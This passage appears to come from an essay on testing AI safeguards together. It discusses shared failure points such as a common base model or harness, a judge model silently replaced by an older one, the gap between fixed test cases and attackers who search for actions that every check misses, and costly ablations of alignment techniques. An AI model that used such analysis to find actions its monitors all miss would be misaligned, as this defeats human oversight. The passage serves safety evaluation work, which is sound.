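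A developer would need to list what the safeguards have in common, such as a base model, a harness or a source of evidence, and repeat the joint test when any of these changes. Some changes are easy to miss. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each reply.

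Testing safeguards together on a fixed set of cases still gives little evidence of how they would perform against someone who searches for an action that all of them miss. Yang's cases did not change in response to the checks, so the results don't show the worst that an attacker could do. A safety case that covers deliberate attacks would need separate evidence from testers who try to defeat the whole system.

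Alignment techniques are harder to test jointly because developers apply them to the same model and cannot observe each one's effect separately in a given case. A developer could train several versions of a model, leaving out one technique at a time, and compare how they behave under the conditions that Dung and Mai list. This would be expensive for a leading model. It would be cheaper with smaller models, but some of the conditions, such as extreme capabilities, may not arise in them.
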